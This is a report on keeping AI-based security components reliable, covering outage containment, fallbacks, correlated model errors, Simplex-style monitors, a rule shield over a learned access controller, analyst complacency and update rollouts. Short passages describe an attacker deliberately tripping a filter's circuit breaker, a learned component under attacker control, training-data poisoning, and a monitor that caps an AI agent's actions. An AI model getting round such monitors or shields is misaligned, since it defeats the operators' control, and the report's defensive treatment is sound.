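The 62.5% comes from a single pipeline at a company with unusually good engineers, so the proportion could be different at other organisations. It also counts only outages that somebody noticed and investigated. If a detector loses recall and nobody notices, the failure may never be counted, which would make the share of machine-learning faults look too small. The study is good evidence that a security team should apply ordinary reliability engineering to its learned components, but it provides little evidence about how often those components give wrong answers while running normally.

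### Containing an outage

Engineers use several standard practices to keep one failed part from disabling the rest.

| Practice | How it works | Failure it contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timeout | Software stops waiting for an answer after a set time | Slow answers |
| Retry limit | Software repeats a failed request only a few times | Overload caused by retries |
| Circuit breaker | Software stops calling a service that keeps failing | Long outages, retired models, withdrawn access |
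| Load shedding | Software postpones or simplifies the least important work | Surges and rate limits |
| Isolation | Each part has its own servers, quota or network | A fault that would spread to other parts |
| Local operation | The detector runs on the machine it protects | Lost network, provider outages |

A timeout matters because waiting requests use up capacity. The average number of requests in progress equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the time each one takes. The invented company receives about 2.3 messages a second. If its filter queries a cloud model that answers in half a second, about one request is in progress at a time. If answers start to take a minute, about 139 are in progress, and a mail server that can handle only 100 at once stops accepting mail. A five-second timeout keeps the number near 12, so the server continues to accept mail, though the messages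 still need a verdict from another source.

Retries help when failures are scattered. If 30% of requests fail at random, two retries reduce the share that fail completely to 2.7%. But if the service is overloaded, retries make the overload worse, as automatic retries did in the Gmail outage. The extra load multiplies when several layers of software retry separately. If three layers each try four times, one message can produce 64 requests. Engineers can let only one layer retry, lengthen the pause after each failure and add a random delay so that clients don't all retry at the same moment. They can also limit retries to, for example, 10% of normal traffic, which caps the extra load however many requests fail.

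A circuit breaker deals with a service that stays down. After a set number of failures, it "opens", meaning that the software stops calling the service and uses the fallback immediately. (This is unrelated to failing open, since the fallback may block everything.) The software periodically sends a single test request and resumes normal calls once the tests succeed. If every request had failed for 78 minutes on 23 November, the invented company's filter would have made about 10,800 useless calls without a breaker, each holding up a message until it timed out. A breaker that opened after 20 failures and then tested the service every 30 seconds would have reduced that to fewer than 180.

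An attacker may try to open the breaker. If certain attachments make the model time out, someone could send 20 of them so that all the company's mail is filtered by the weaker rules, and then send the real attack. One defence is to move any message that repeatedly causes a timeout into a separate queue, and to open the breaker only when requests from many unrelated senders fail or when a simple test message fails too.

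Load shedding helps when a service works but can't keep up with demand. Suppose a detector can check 100 files a second and 150 arrive. Without shedding, the queue grows by 50 files a second, and after ten minutes a new file has to wait five minutes. If half the demand is routine rescanning of old files, postponing that work leaves 75 new files a second, which the detector can handle. Shedding is riskier when it means passing new files unchecked, because an attacker can create the surge. Postponed work also needs to be recorded so that it gets done later.

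When a provider enforces a rate limit, it sheds load without knowing which of a customer's requests are urgent. The customer can reserve part of its quota for alerts about important machines. It can also use separate accounts for separate jobs, so that a burst of requests from the sales department's chatbot doesn't exhaust the triage agent's quota. This isolates the jobs from each other only if the provider sets limits for each account rather than for the whole company.

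Isolating customers from one another also seems to work. The May outage did not affect SentinelOne's federal customers, who use a separate government cloud. Anthropic's status page showed 100% uptime for Claude for Government over the same 90 days in which the general API was at 99.46%. Neither case proves that separation was the reason, since government services may also have less traffic and fewer changes.

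Of these options, running the model locally protects against the widest range of outages, including the loss of a provider. The model has to be small enough for the machine, which usually makes it less capable, and the company has to keep it up to date. If every machine gets its updates from the same source, one bad file can still disable them all.

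## What takes over when the AI component is switched off

The table lists the invented company's options for its mail filter when the learned component is switched off, in the order the company would usually try them. Signatures are patterns that identify particular known attacks.

| Fallback | Coverage | Speed | Main cost | Failures it may share with the learned filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
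| Earlier or simpler model | All mail, with lower recall | About the same | Storage and regular tests | Drift, evasion, older poisoning, the same servers |
| Another provider's model | All mail, if the company has tested it | Up to several seconds | A fee per message | Common suppliers, similar mistakes, planted instructions |
| Fixed rules and signatures | Known kinds of attack (80% of attacks here) | Milliseconds | Constant upkeep | Faults in the software that reads messages |
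| Stricter default policy | Any kind of mail the policy names | Immediate | Delayed or refused business | Missing or false information about a message |
| Human review | 1.5% of a day's mail | Minutes per message | Salaries | Missing records, trust in the filter's earlier verdicts |

The options are listed roughly from the smallest loss of service to the largest, but the cause of the failure can rule out those near the top. An earlier version is the best substitute after a bad update but a poor one after evasion, because a trick that works on the current version may well work on its predecessor. If a cloud provider is down, a small model on the company's own servers still works. If someone has poisoned the training data, the company needs a fallback that was not trained on it, such as its hand-written rules.

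A fallback can also fail along with the primary when both depend on the same earlier step. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a system for detecting AI-generated images in which three versions of one detector use the same method to choose which parts of an image to examine. When that method fails on an image with abnormal dimensions, none of the three gives an answer. A mail filter and its replacement would have the same problem if both used the same faulty program to open attachments.

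### Whether different models make the same mistakes

During an outage, only the backup's own accuracy matters, because the primary is giving no verdicts. Mistakes shared by both become a problem when the primary is running but wrong, and the company wants another model to replace or check it.

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A security team would naturally pick the two most accurate models it could find as primary and backup, but those models are more likely to share errors.

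Voting among models does not solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Comparing models in pairs can also understate how often every model in a group fails on the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on 17 problems (5.2%), about twice the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs. The exact ratio is uncertain because 17 is a small number and errors in the answer key would produce the same pattern.

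The best security evidence that AI models tend to miss the same vulnerabilities comes from *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), which gave ten small or inexpensive models source code containing 95 real vulnerabilities. Each model had four attempts. There were 21 vulnerabilities that every model found and 11 that no model found. If the models had missed vulnerabilities independently at their measured rates, the expected number missed by all ten would have been about 0.03. The true overlap may be even larger, because AI originally discovered all 95, so the set excludes any vulnerability that AI cannot find.

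Mixing models still helped a little. One attempt by each of the four best models found 68 vulnerabilities on average, while four attempts by the best model found 65. Twelve attempts spread over three cheap models found 70 and cost about half as much as the best model's four attempts.

Detectors can differ more when they use different kinds of input. *Image-Based Techniques and Ensemble Soft Voting for Malware Classification* (2026) found that classifiers using the same kind of features disagreed on about 17% of cases, and those using different kinds on about 22%. Coming from different vendors is weaker evidence that detectors differ, since *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that vendors train on overlapping public data. Tsegai and colleagues found that a language model reviewing its own work within the same conversation could introduce new errors, so their improved system reviews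 each verdict in a separate conversation.

A company can measure how often a candidate fallback would miss the same attacks as its AI filter by running the candidate on attacks the filter is known to have missed. Suppose two candidates both have 97% recall overall, but one catches 120 of 200 such attacks and the other catches 40. They are equally good replacements during an outage, but the first is much better when the filter is running and misses an attack.

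### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers have a standard design, called Simplex, for handing over from a complex component to a simple one. It dates from the 1990s, and engineers first used it to test new controllers safely on critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts:

1. A high-performance controller normally runs the system. It may be a neural network, and nobody has to prove that it is safe.
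2. A safe controller is much simpler. It may do no more than bring the machine to a halt or keep it stable.
3. A monitor decides whether the high-performance controller can safely stay in charge, and hands over to the safe controller if not.

Some aircraft avoid hitting the ground by automatically switching from a primary controller to a safe one. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the safe controller in one such system performs a fixed manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft and pulling up. The primary controller in such a design can be software or a human pilot.

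The safety guarantee comes from the monitor and the safe controller, so engineers traditionally certify both in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that runtime checks can replace the advance proof for the safe controller. In one of their case studies, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

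Designs also differ in whether the AI controller can regain control after the handover. In the traditional Simplex design, the safe controller stays in charge permanently, as Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. Their version retrains the neural controller while the safe one is running and lets it take over again. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) allows a return once the system is safe and stable. This matters because the safe controller may perform worse.

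Interest in the Simplex design has grown because nobody can fully verify most learned components. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes Simplex as the layer that uses test results and proofs to set limits on a running system.

Simplex is harder to apply to a detector. An aircraft's monitor can measure altitude and speed, but a mail filter's monitor cannot measure whether a message is malicious. If it could, the company would use the monitor as the filter. Mail filtering also has no equivalent of the aircraft's recovery maneuver, rolling and pulling up, except perhaps holding every message.

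The design suits an AI agent's actions much better, because software can measure them. Suppose an agent in a SOC is allowed to disconnect infected machines from the network. A monitor can count the disconnections, block the sixth attempt in an hour, and pass the case to an analyst. This works without anyone knowing whether the agent's reasoning was right.

### Fixed rules with the last word

*Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (Sarghaleh and Hazrati, October 2026) examined a design that descends from Simplex. A learned component decides whether to grant each access request, using attributes such as the person's department and the document type. A small fixed program, the shield, then checks the request against a list of requests that nobody may grant. It refuses anything on the list and leaves all other decisions unchanged.

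Sarghaleh and Hazrati prove that the system never grants a request on the list of forbidden requests if the shield runs correctly on every request and recognises every listed one. This holds even if an attacker fully controls the learned component, because the shield ignores that component's output for listed requests. They also prove that the shield makes no difference to requests that are not on the list. In a test on a policy the researchers wrote themselves, the learned component granted 27.6% of the forbidden requests missing from the list, with or without the shield.

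The shield may fail to recognise a request if it receives incomplete information. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of listed requests that it fails to recognise, and $g$ the share of those that the learned component grants. The system then grants a listed request with probability

$$\varepsilon g \le \varepsilon.$$

The two sides are equal only when the learned component grants everything that gets past the shield.

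Missing attributes were the largest source of such failures. For example, a rule that bars contractors from payroll records does not apply to someone whose employment type is blank. In the test policy, the shield missed 59.8% of listed requests because of missing attributes. An honestly trained component granted only 2.8% of the listed requests, but one that approved every request granted all 59.8%. Protecting the component from attackers would therefore not be enough, because the company also has to protect the directory that supplies the attributes.

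The shield could fail closed by refusing any request that leaves blank a field a rule needs, but a fault in the directory could then lock out most of the staff. In a separate test, corrupted attributes caused the shield to misclassify 44.2% of unlisted requests as listed. These errors did not grant any access wrongly, but they would have stopped a lot of ordinary work.

The list itself can also be wrong. One of the two researchers and three language models each wrote rules from the plain-English descriptions of public access policies. Even among rules based on an explicit restriction, 50% to 70% blocked at least one request that the policy allowed, depending on the writer. For instance, one description said that only the sales department could view invoices, but another rule let auditors read them. On the two policies that contained explicit restrictions, the unchecked lists would have refused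 16% to 78% of all legitimate access.

The remedy is quick where the full policy exists in machine-readable form, because software can compare every rule with every possible request. This took about a tenth of a second for all five policies. With checked lists, the shield stopped every listed request without refusing any legitimate one, while the learned component alone would have granted 41% of the listed requests under one policy and 21% under the other. But the checked lists covered only 4.2% and 15.7% of possible requests, so the guarantee does not apply to most requests.

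### Amazon's case against fallbacks

The shield runs on every request, so any fault in it is likely to show up soon, whereas most fallbacks run only in emergencies. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, by the engineer Jacob Gabrielson, explains why Amazon almost never uses fallbacks. His 2019 blog post of the same title traces the argument to an internal document from 2006.

Gabrielson argues that fallbacks are hard to test, because engineers cannot easily reproduce the conditions that trigger them. A bug can stay hidden for years, until the people who wrote the code have forgotten how it works. The fallback may also put a sudden load on other systems that are already under strain. If the fallback were more reliable than the primary system, the company should be using it all the time.

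In about 2001, a fallback made an Amazon outage much worse. Amazon's website showed shipping speeds from a supply-chain database. Each web server kept a cache, a local store of recent answers, and queried the database directly if its cache failed. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at around the same time and every server queried the database at once. The database locked up, the whole website went down, and Amazon's warehouses stopped worldwide. Without the fallback, the website would only have stopped showing shipping speeds.

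The invented company could make the same mistake. Suppose its old rules look up every sender in the staff directory, which the learned filter doesn't do. After a four-hour stoppage, the rules would have 33,333 messages to process at once. If the lookups overloaded the directory, employees across the company would be unable to log in.

The argument for having no fallback is weaker for security, though. Amazon could do without shipping speeds for an afternoon, but an hour without any mail filter lets through 83 attacks, compared with about 17 under the old rules. Without those rules, the company could only fail open or fail closed. AWS also accepts some kinds of degraded service. *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies* suggests, for example, putting new data in a queue while the main database is unavailable.

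Gabrielson suggests running the fallback continuously and giving it equal standing with the main system, for instance by choosing at random between their answers. This causes more errors when the fallback is less accurate. If the old rules alone decided 1% of the company's mail, they would let through about four attacks a day instead of 0.4, or roughly 1,300 more a year. Running the rules in the background avoids these extra errors but does not test whether the rules can quarantine a message.

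The company could also avoid the need for a switch by holding any message that either filter flags. If the two filters make mistakes independently, 8 attacks a day would get through instead of 40. If the learned filter stopped, the rules would already be holding mail. Together the filters would hold 3,179 messages a day, 179 more than the analysts can review, so the company would first have to remove a few of the rules that cause the most false positives.

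*Silent Blindness* (2026) measured how much redundancy helps malware detectors built into computer chips. The worst single hardware fault cut one neural network's recall to zero, but when ten networks voted, no single fault brought recall below 63.6%. The ten networks need ten times the chip area, and voting does not correct a mistake that all ten have learned.

A company can also reduce its need for a fallback by sending out data before anyone needs it. AWS gives its servers login credentials that stay valid for many hours, so the servers keep working if the system that distributes credentials breaks. A security team could similarly store verdicts for common files on each laptop.

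### What human review can cover

People are the last fallback in many plans, but they can do very little of the work. The company's ten analysts would need 67 days to read one day's mail, and that estimate may be optimistic. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a Microsoft experiment in which professional analysts without AI took about 57 minutes to judge 25 emails. At that pace, ten people working eight hours a day without a break would get through about 2,100 messages daily and need 95 days for one day's mail.

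Those analysts also made many mistakes. They caught 79% of the attacks, about the same as the company's old rules, but labelled 35% of one large group of harmless emails as malicious. The rules mislabel 0.5% of harmless mail. The comparison is unfair to the analysts, because employees had already reported every email in the experiment as suspicious. Still, the experiment gives little reason to expect people to outperform a decent set of rules on routine mail.

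Analysts find many more attacks when the mail is ranked first. Among 3,000 messages chosen at random, they would find about 24. Suppose a simple ranking, based on new senders and requests for payment, puts 30% of the day's attacks into the top 3,000. The analysts would then see 600 attacks and recognise about 474, or 24% of the day's total. Messages outside the top 3,000 would still need another fallback.

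Having analysts review more alerts can lower the number of attacks caught. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models analysts who recognise 90% of real attacks. When they review all alerts instead of 12%, false alarms that lead to action fall from 12.6% to 0.7%, but detection also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%, because the analysts dismiss some real attacks. These figures are calculated rather than observed, and they depend on the assumed 90% recognition rate.

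### Automation complacency

People who work with an accurate system may stop checking it carefully. Bono's experiment provides direct evidence of this in security. Researchers randomly assigned 167 analysts to three groups, one of which saw an AI agent's verdicts and explanations. The agent had made no mistakes on the emails in the study, so the researchers created mistakes by reversing some of its verdicts and attaching plausible explanations.

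| Analysts' response | With AI verdicts | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed an attack that the agent had wrongly cleared | 46% | 17% |
| Correctly cleared an email that the agent had cleared | 86% | 65% |
| Wrongly flagged an email that the agent had wrongly flagged | 54% | 48% |

The difference in the last row could easily be due to chance. Analysts therefore seem to have checked the emails the agent flagged about as carefully as they would have without it, but trusted it too much when it labelled an email harmless.

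Bono concludes that people need not review the emails the agent clears, since they mostly agree with it anyway. The data also support hiding the agent's verdicts from people who are meant to find its misses, since analysts who saw no verdict caught 83% of the attacks that the agent had been made to miss. Without the verdicts, though, people would also flag more harmless mail.

There is little other evidence from security. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few studies have tested how trust signals, such as confidence scores, affect analysts' decisions. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reports that analysts in a university SOC reused an AI assistant's output in their closing reports in more than 90% of cases. They could have been complacent, or the output could have been good enough to reuse.

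Studies outside security are consistent with Bono's. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that 61% of people adopted a wrong AI suggestion on a set of difficult general tasks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help and were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Analysts will probably overrule an AI's verdicts less often if they have to fill in a long form to do so.

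### Loss of skill

A manual fallback also depends on people who can still do the work. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) argues that AI could erode analysts' skills and remove the entry-level tasks from which newcomers learn. It cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 warning that former manual operators were supervising the automated systems of the time, and that later generations would lack their skills. The argument is plausible, but it does not measure skill loss among security analysts.

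Medicine has conflicting measurements of how well doctors work without AI after it has been introduced. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports on a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who examine the bowel for growths called adenomas. After their clinics introduced AI, the share of unassisted examinations in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. But the study compared different patients in two three-month periods. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the two groups differed in ways that affect detection, and that other measures of the doctors' performance did not fall significantly.

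*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after they used AI, over 5,013 examinations. The doctors found growths of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of examinations before they had the AI and in 30.0% after losing it. This is the stronger design because it compares each doctor with themselves, but the study is too small to rule out a modest loss of skill.

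Analysts do more than spot problems on a screen. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* summarises aviation research which found that automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Analysts would need those same abilities if their AI agent stopped working. A SOC whose analysts can read 200 alerts a day could give them 20 without the agent's verdict. This would keep them in practice between drills and show which attacks the agent had missed.

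### Reverting to conventional control in industry

The most specific official advice on fallbacks for AI concerns operational technology, the equipment that monitors and controls physical processes in places such as power plants and water treatment plants. Operational technology also includes electronic door locks and other physical access controls. The advice is in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from seven countries published in December 2025.

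The guidance tells operators to make sure that any process using AI can revert to traditional automation or manual control. They should set thresholds for reverting, such as the point at which the AI's outputs no longer meet performance or safety requirements. Their incident plans and safety procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. The agencies also say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

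The guidance gives no numbers for the thresholds, which is reasonable because safe limits depend on the equipment. Operators can often base the thresholds on physical measurements, as a Simplex monitor does. Suppose an AI system controls the temperature in a chemical tank that is safe up to 90 °C. The operator could return control to a conventional thermostat at 80 °C, provided the tank heats slowly enough for the thermostat to act in time. The temperature reading should come from a sensor that the AI system cannot alter.

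CISA and its partners also warn that staff may lose the manual skills they would need if the AI failed. They recommend training people to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage readings or their own senses.

Manual control also requires a human interface. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) warns that designers of AI-run industrial systems may leave it out, in which case even a skilled operator could not take over. Buyers can prevent this by following another part of the CISA guidance, which advises them to agree with vendors on when AI features can be disabled and to keep control over disabling them.

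## Releasing updates, rolling back and returning to service

A fallback gives engineers time to repair the learned component. They release the repair as an update, but updates cause many of the failures that fallbacks are meant to handle. Security teams still have to update often, because attackers change their methods quickly and an old detector misses more of their attacks.

Cloudflare's second outage, on 5 December 2025, began as the company was urgently trying to protect customers before attackers could exploit a vulnerability in React, a popular framework for building websites. Engineers made a configuration change to a tool that the company's analysts use to improve attack signatures. Such changes reach 90% of Cloudflare's servers within seconds, and this one set off a fault that cut off 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare already released new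 software in stages, but it did not do the same for configuration changes.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that runs on customers' computers. On 19 July 2024, the company sent out a faulty file that made Windows machines crash and restart repeatedly. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* gives Microsoft's estimate of about 8.5 million affected machines, which was under 1% of all Windows devices but included many at hospitals and airlines.

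The faulty file contained patterns that engineers had written to recognise suspicious behaviour, not a learned component. CrowdStrike sends these patterns separately so that customers get them sooner. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that Falcon's AI models ship inside full software releases. But a new model or feature file sent by a similarly fast route could fail in the same way.

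In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a type of pattern for detecting attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. The definition of this type listed 21 input fields, but Falcon's code supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm at first, because every pattern accepted any value in the last field and Falcon never had to read it. One of two patterns released on 19 July required a specific value there, so Falcon tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of the list in memory and crashed. This part of Falcon loads early when Windows starts and runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Because it runs in the kernel, its crash brought down the whole machine.

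CrowdStrike's checks all missed the fault. The validator compared the new patterns with the definition, which contained the wrong number. The automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all of which accepted any value in the last field. Engineers had stress-tested the new type with one sample pattern but did not run each later pattern through the program that would use it. CrowdStrike also released the file without staging the rollout. Machines crashed the next time Windows sent Falcon a relevant notification, so a trial on a few hundred computers would probably have exposed the fault within minutes.

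By 29 July, about 99% of Windows machines running Falcon were online again. CrowdStrike now checks the number of fields when it builds the software, stops the program from reading past the end of the list, and tests every new pattern. It also releases patterns to successively larger groups of machines, and customers can choose where and when they receive them. A hospital could update office laptops before the computers in its operating theatres, although the theatre computers would then get new protection later.

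### The outages of November 2026

A series of outages in November 2026 revived the argument about hurried updates. The table draws on *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) and *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026).

| Organisation | Date | Stated cause | Link to an update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
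| Microsoft 365 | 12–13 November | Defect in an update from July | Confirmed by Microsoft |
| Federal Aviation Administration | 13 November | Router fault in Arkansas | None stated |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | Software bug affecting internal hardware | None stated |
| Apple | 17 November | Internal update | Confirmed by Apple |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | 17 November | Failure during scheduled maintenance | Asserted by Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence |

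Clayton said that some NSA systems had not come back up after staff patched vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. He also attributed the wider run of outages to patching on a much larger scale than before. This is plausible because AI models have recently found thousands of vulnerabilities and administrators have less time to prepare each patch. But only two of the five organisations in the table have themselves blamed an update. Microsoft's July update also came months before the October alert about PHP, and the company did not say what the update was meant to fix.

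The best documented outage is Microsoft's, which began at 16:20 UTC on 12 November and affected customers for almost 24 hours, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. The July update had gone to the gateway servers that connect users to their mail. Under heavy load, it made servers freeze, especially newer ones with many processor cores. Constantin reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (2026) that Microsoft had tested the update mainly on weaker machines.

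Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that exposed the defect: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. (The preliminary report had attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated fault.) Software moved traffic from each frozen server to a healthy one, which then froze as well. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. Microsoft Defender was among the services affected.

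A staged release would probably not have prevented this, because the update had already run worldwide for more than three months. Each stage tests an update only under the conditions that occur during that stage. Engineers can cover more conditions by testing at peak load on the same kind of hardware as in production, with some servers switched off.

The update was also hard to undo because it was months old. Microsoft's usual rollback tools could not reverse it quickly, so engineers wrote a new update that restored the old behaviour. They began installing it 15 hours after the outage started. A security team that relies on rollback should check how far back its tools can go, and whether they can undo one old change without removing every later one.

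### From validation to automatic rollback

Engineers combine several safeguards when they release an update:

1. Input validation checks that the software can read a new file and that its contents are within set limits, such as a maximum number of features. The most reliable check loads the file with the same code that production uses.
2. In shadow running, the new version scores live events while the current version still decides what happens to them. Engineers compare the two sets of verdicts.
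3. In a staged release, the new version takes over for a small group of users or machines, then for larger groups, with a wait between stages.
4. Health checks compare measurements from each group, such as crashes, response times and the share of events blocked, with limits that the engineers set in advance.
5. Automatic rollback restores the last known good version when a measurement crosses its limit. The restored version must predate any poisoning.

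Automatic rollback controlled by a central server needs a working connection, so a machine that crashes every time it starts may never download the corrected file. Software on the machine can instead count failed starts and restore the previous file after, say, the second one.

Cloudflare's redesign extends these safeguards to model data. Every team that runs a service must define which measurements show whether a release has succeeded, how the release will proceed, and what to do if it fails. New software goes first to employees' traffic, then to a growing share of customers, beginning with those on free plans. A tool called Snapstone now packages configuration and data files, including files like the one that caused the November 2025 outage, and releases them in the same way.

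Staged releases can still be frequent. Cloudflare has divided the system that runs customers' code into separate copies for different groups of customers. The least critical copies get updates sooner and more often. In one period of seven days, the company started more than 50 releases of this system, some overlapping.

Crash counts and response times do not reveal a model that fails silently, so the health checks should also cover the scores themselves.

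### What a trial on 1% of the mail can detect

Suppose the invented company sends 1% of its mail through a new version of its learned filter, or 2,000 messages a day, 20 of which are attacks. The table compares a healthy version with three faulty ones.

| Fault in the new version | Healthy version, per day | Faulty version, per day | What staff see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It crashes on every message | 0 errors | 2,000 errors | The first error within about a minute |
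| Its false-positive rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5% | 2 good messages held | 10 good messages held | Good messages among the held mail |
| Its recall falls from 98% to 80% | 0.4 attacks missed | 4 attacks missed | Nothing that marks them as attacks |

Analysts soon notice the false positives because they review everything the filter holds. If the company stops the trial whenever the new version holds six or more good messages in a day, it will catch the faulty version on the first day about 93% of the time. A healthy version would trigger the same rule less than 2% of the time.

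Missed attacks are much harder to notice. If users report 5% of them, the faulty version leads to one report every five days on average. The number of held messages falls from about 22 a day to 18, but it takes more than two weeks to reliably distinguish that drop from chance, even if attackers keep sending the same amount. A larger trial would give clearer totals, but it would also expose more users to a bad filter, and the missed attacks would still be unlabelled.

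The company can get labels by running the old version in the background on the trial's mail. Each day it would flag about four attacks that the faulty version passes, along with about two good messages. Analysts could review those six messages in a few minutes.

Shadow running on all the mail before the trial is better still. The current filter holds 1,960 attacks a day, and analysts confirm them as part of their normal work. A new version with 80% recall would have passed about 390 of these if the two versions make mistakes independently, and at least 360 even if it repeats every mistake of the current filter. A healthy new version would have passed about 39 at most, so the difference would be obvious within hours, with no extra risk to users.

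This comparison cannot reveal attacks that both versions miss. If the company retrained the filter to catch a new kind of phishing, it needs labelled examples of that phishing to check whether the retraining worked. Planted attacks can supply some of these examples, and 200 planted attacks are equally informative whether the new version handles 1% of the mail or all of it. The company still needs the trial, because shadow running does not test the quarantine step.

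### Choosing the speed of a release

Waiting has a cost that depends on what the update is for. Suppose a new kind of phishing makes up a fifth of the company's attacks, or 400 a day, and the current filter passes all of it. An update would stop it completely. Two possible schedules compare with an immediate release as follows:

| Schedule | New attacks let through during the release | Faults it would probably catch |
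| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone at once | 0 | None before they reach everyone |
| One hour: 1% of mail for 10 minutes, 10% for 20, 50% for 30 | 12 | Crashes and very large errors |
| One day: 1% of mail for 4 hours, 10% for 8, 50% for 12 | 286 | Also a fivefold rise in false positives |

For an urgent update like this, the one-hour schedule is a good compromise because it lets through few extra attacks and would expose a crash like CrowdStrike's at the first stage. For a routine monthly retraining that restores two percentage points of recall, the one-day schedule lets through only about 29 extra attacks, so there is little reason to release it faster.

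If the company first blocks the new phishing with a temporary rule, only the rule has to be released on the one-hour schedule, and the retrained filter can have several days of shadow running and trials. The rule still needs to run on only 1% of the mail for its first ten minutes, because the CrowdStrike file was also a small, urgent set of rules.

### When Microsoft's filters blocked good mail

Microsoft's mail services have repeatedly blocked or flagged legitimate messages and links because of a faulty model, rule or update.

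| When | What went wrong | Microsoft's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22–24 April 2025 | A model marked mail with Adobe links as spam | Corrected the error after two days |
| From 25 April 2025 | A model marked mail from Gmail as spam | Restored the previous version of the model |
| September 2025 | An anti-spam system flagged safe links nested inside other links | Confirmed the links were safe and worked on a permanent fix |
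| 5–12 February 2026 | An updated rule about links quarantined good mail as phishing | Allowed the links, then released the mail gradually |
| November 2026 | A faulty update rejected some mail to Outlook.com | Rolled back the update |

TechRadar and BornCity describe the first two cases. Cybersecurity News reported that the third also affected links in Teams chats and sent administrators false alerts about malicious clicks.

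The February case shows how long recovery can take after engineers have found a likely cause. The incident began at 00:26 UTC on 5 February. About 17 hours later, Microsoft had put the affected links on an allow list and planned a final test with some users. By the next morning, it expected new mail to arrive normally and was releasing the held messages. IsDown's *Some users' legitimate email messages may be marked as phishing* (2026) reproduces the updates that followed. On 7 February, some customers reported newly quarantined mail. On 9 February, engineers found a problem with unblocking some links, which they had to solve before releasing more messages. Microsoft did not confirm until 12 February that the fault was no longer catching new mail. Its *EX1227432* (2026) puts the end of the incident at 14:00 that day.

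The allow list probably let Microsoft keep the rest of the rule, which was meant to catch more sophisticated phishing. Rolling back the whole rule might have ended the false positives sooner but would have removed that protection. However, an attacker who can place a page on an approved site may get past the filter, so each entry on the list needs an expiry date, like other temporary rules.

The November fault affected Microsoft's consumer addresses, not Exchange Online, and was harder to repair for individual users because the servers rejected messages instead of quarantining them. Windows Central's *That missing Outlook email may never have arrived* explains that recipients could not find the mail in their spam folders and senders had to send it again. A company can avoid this by letting a new filter quarantine messages but not reject them during its trial.

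### Returning to service

Microsoft describes a three-stage approach to repairing AI systems that misbehave. In the first hour, responders reduce the harm by blocking known bad inputs, adding filters or restricting access. Over the next 24 hours, they look for broader patterns and extend these measures to thousands of related items, mostly through automation. Then they fix the source of the problem, for example by updating a classifier or changing a model, which may take much longer. Microsoft considers allow and block lists necessary in an emergency but unlikely to work as a permanent solution.

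Microsoft wrote these stages mainly for systems that produce harmful content, but they also suit a faulty detector. The hypothetical company might switch to the old rules in the first hour and search for other messages with the same fault over the next day. It would restore the learned filter only in the third stage, after the filter had passed acceptance tests.

Those tests should include the inputs that caused the incident, variations on them, planted attacks and a sample of legitimate mail. Testers need to run a language-model analyst on each test case many times because its answers vary. An analyst that wrongly closes a case one time in ten has a 90% chance of passing a single test but only a 12% chance of passing 20 repetitions without a mistake.

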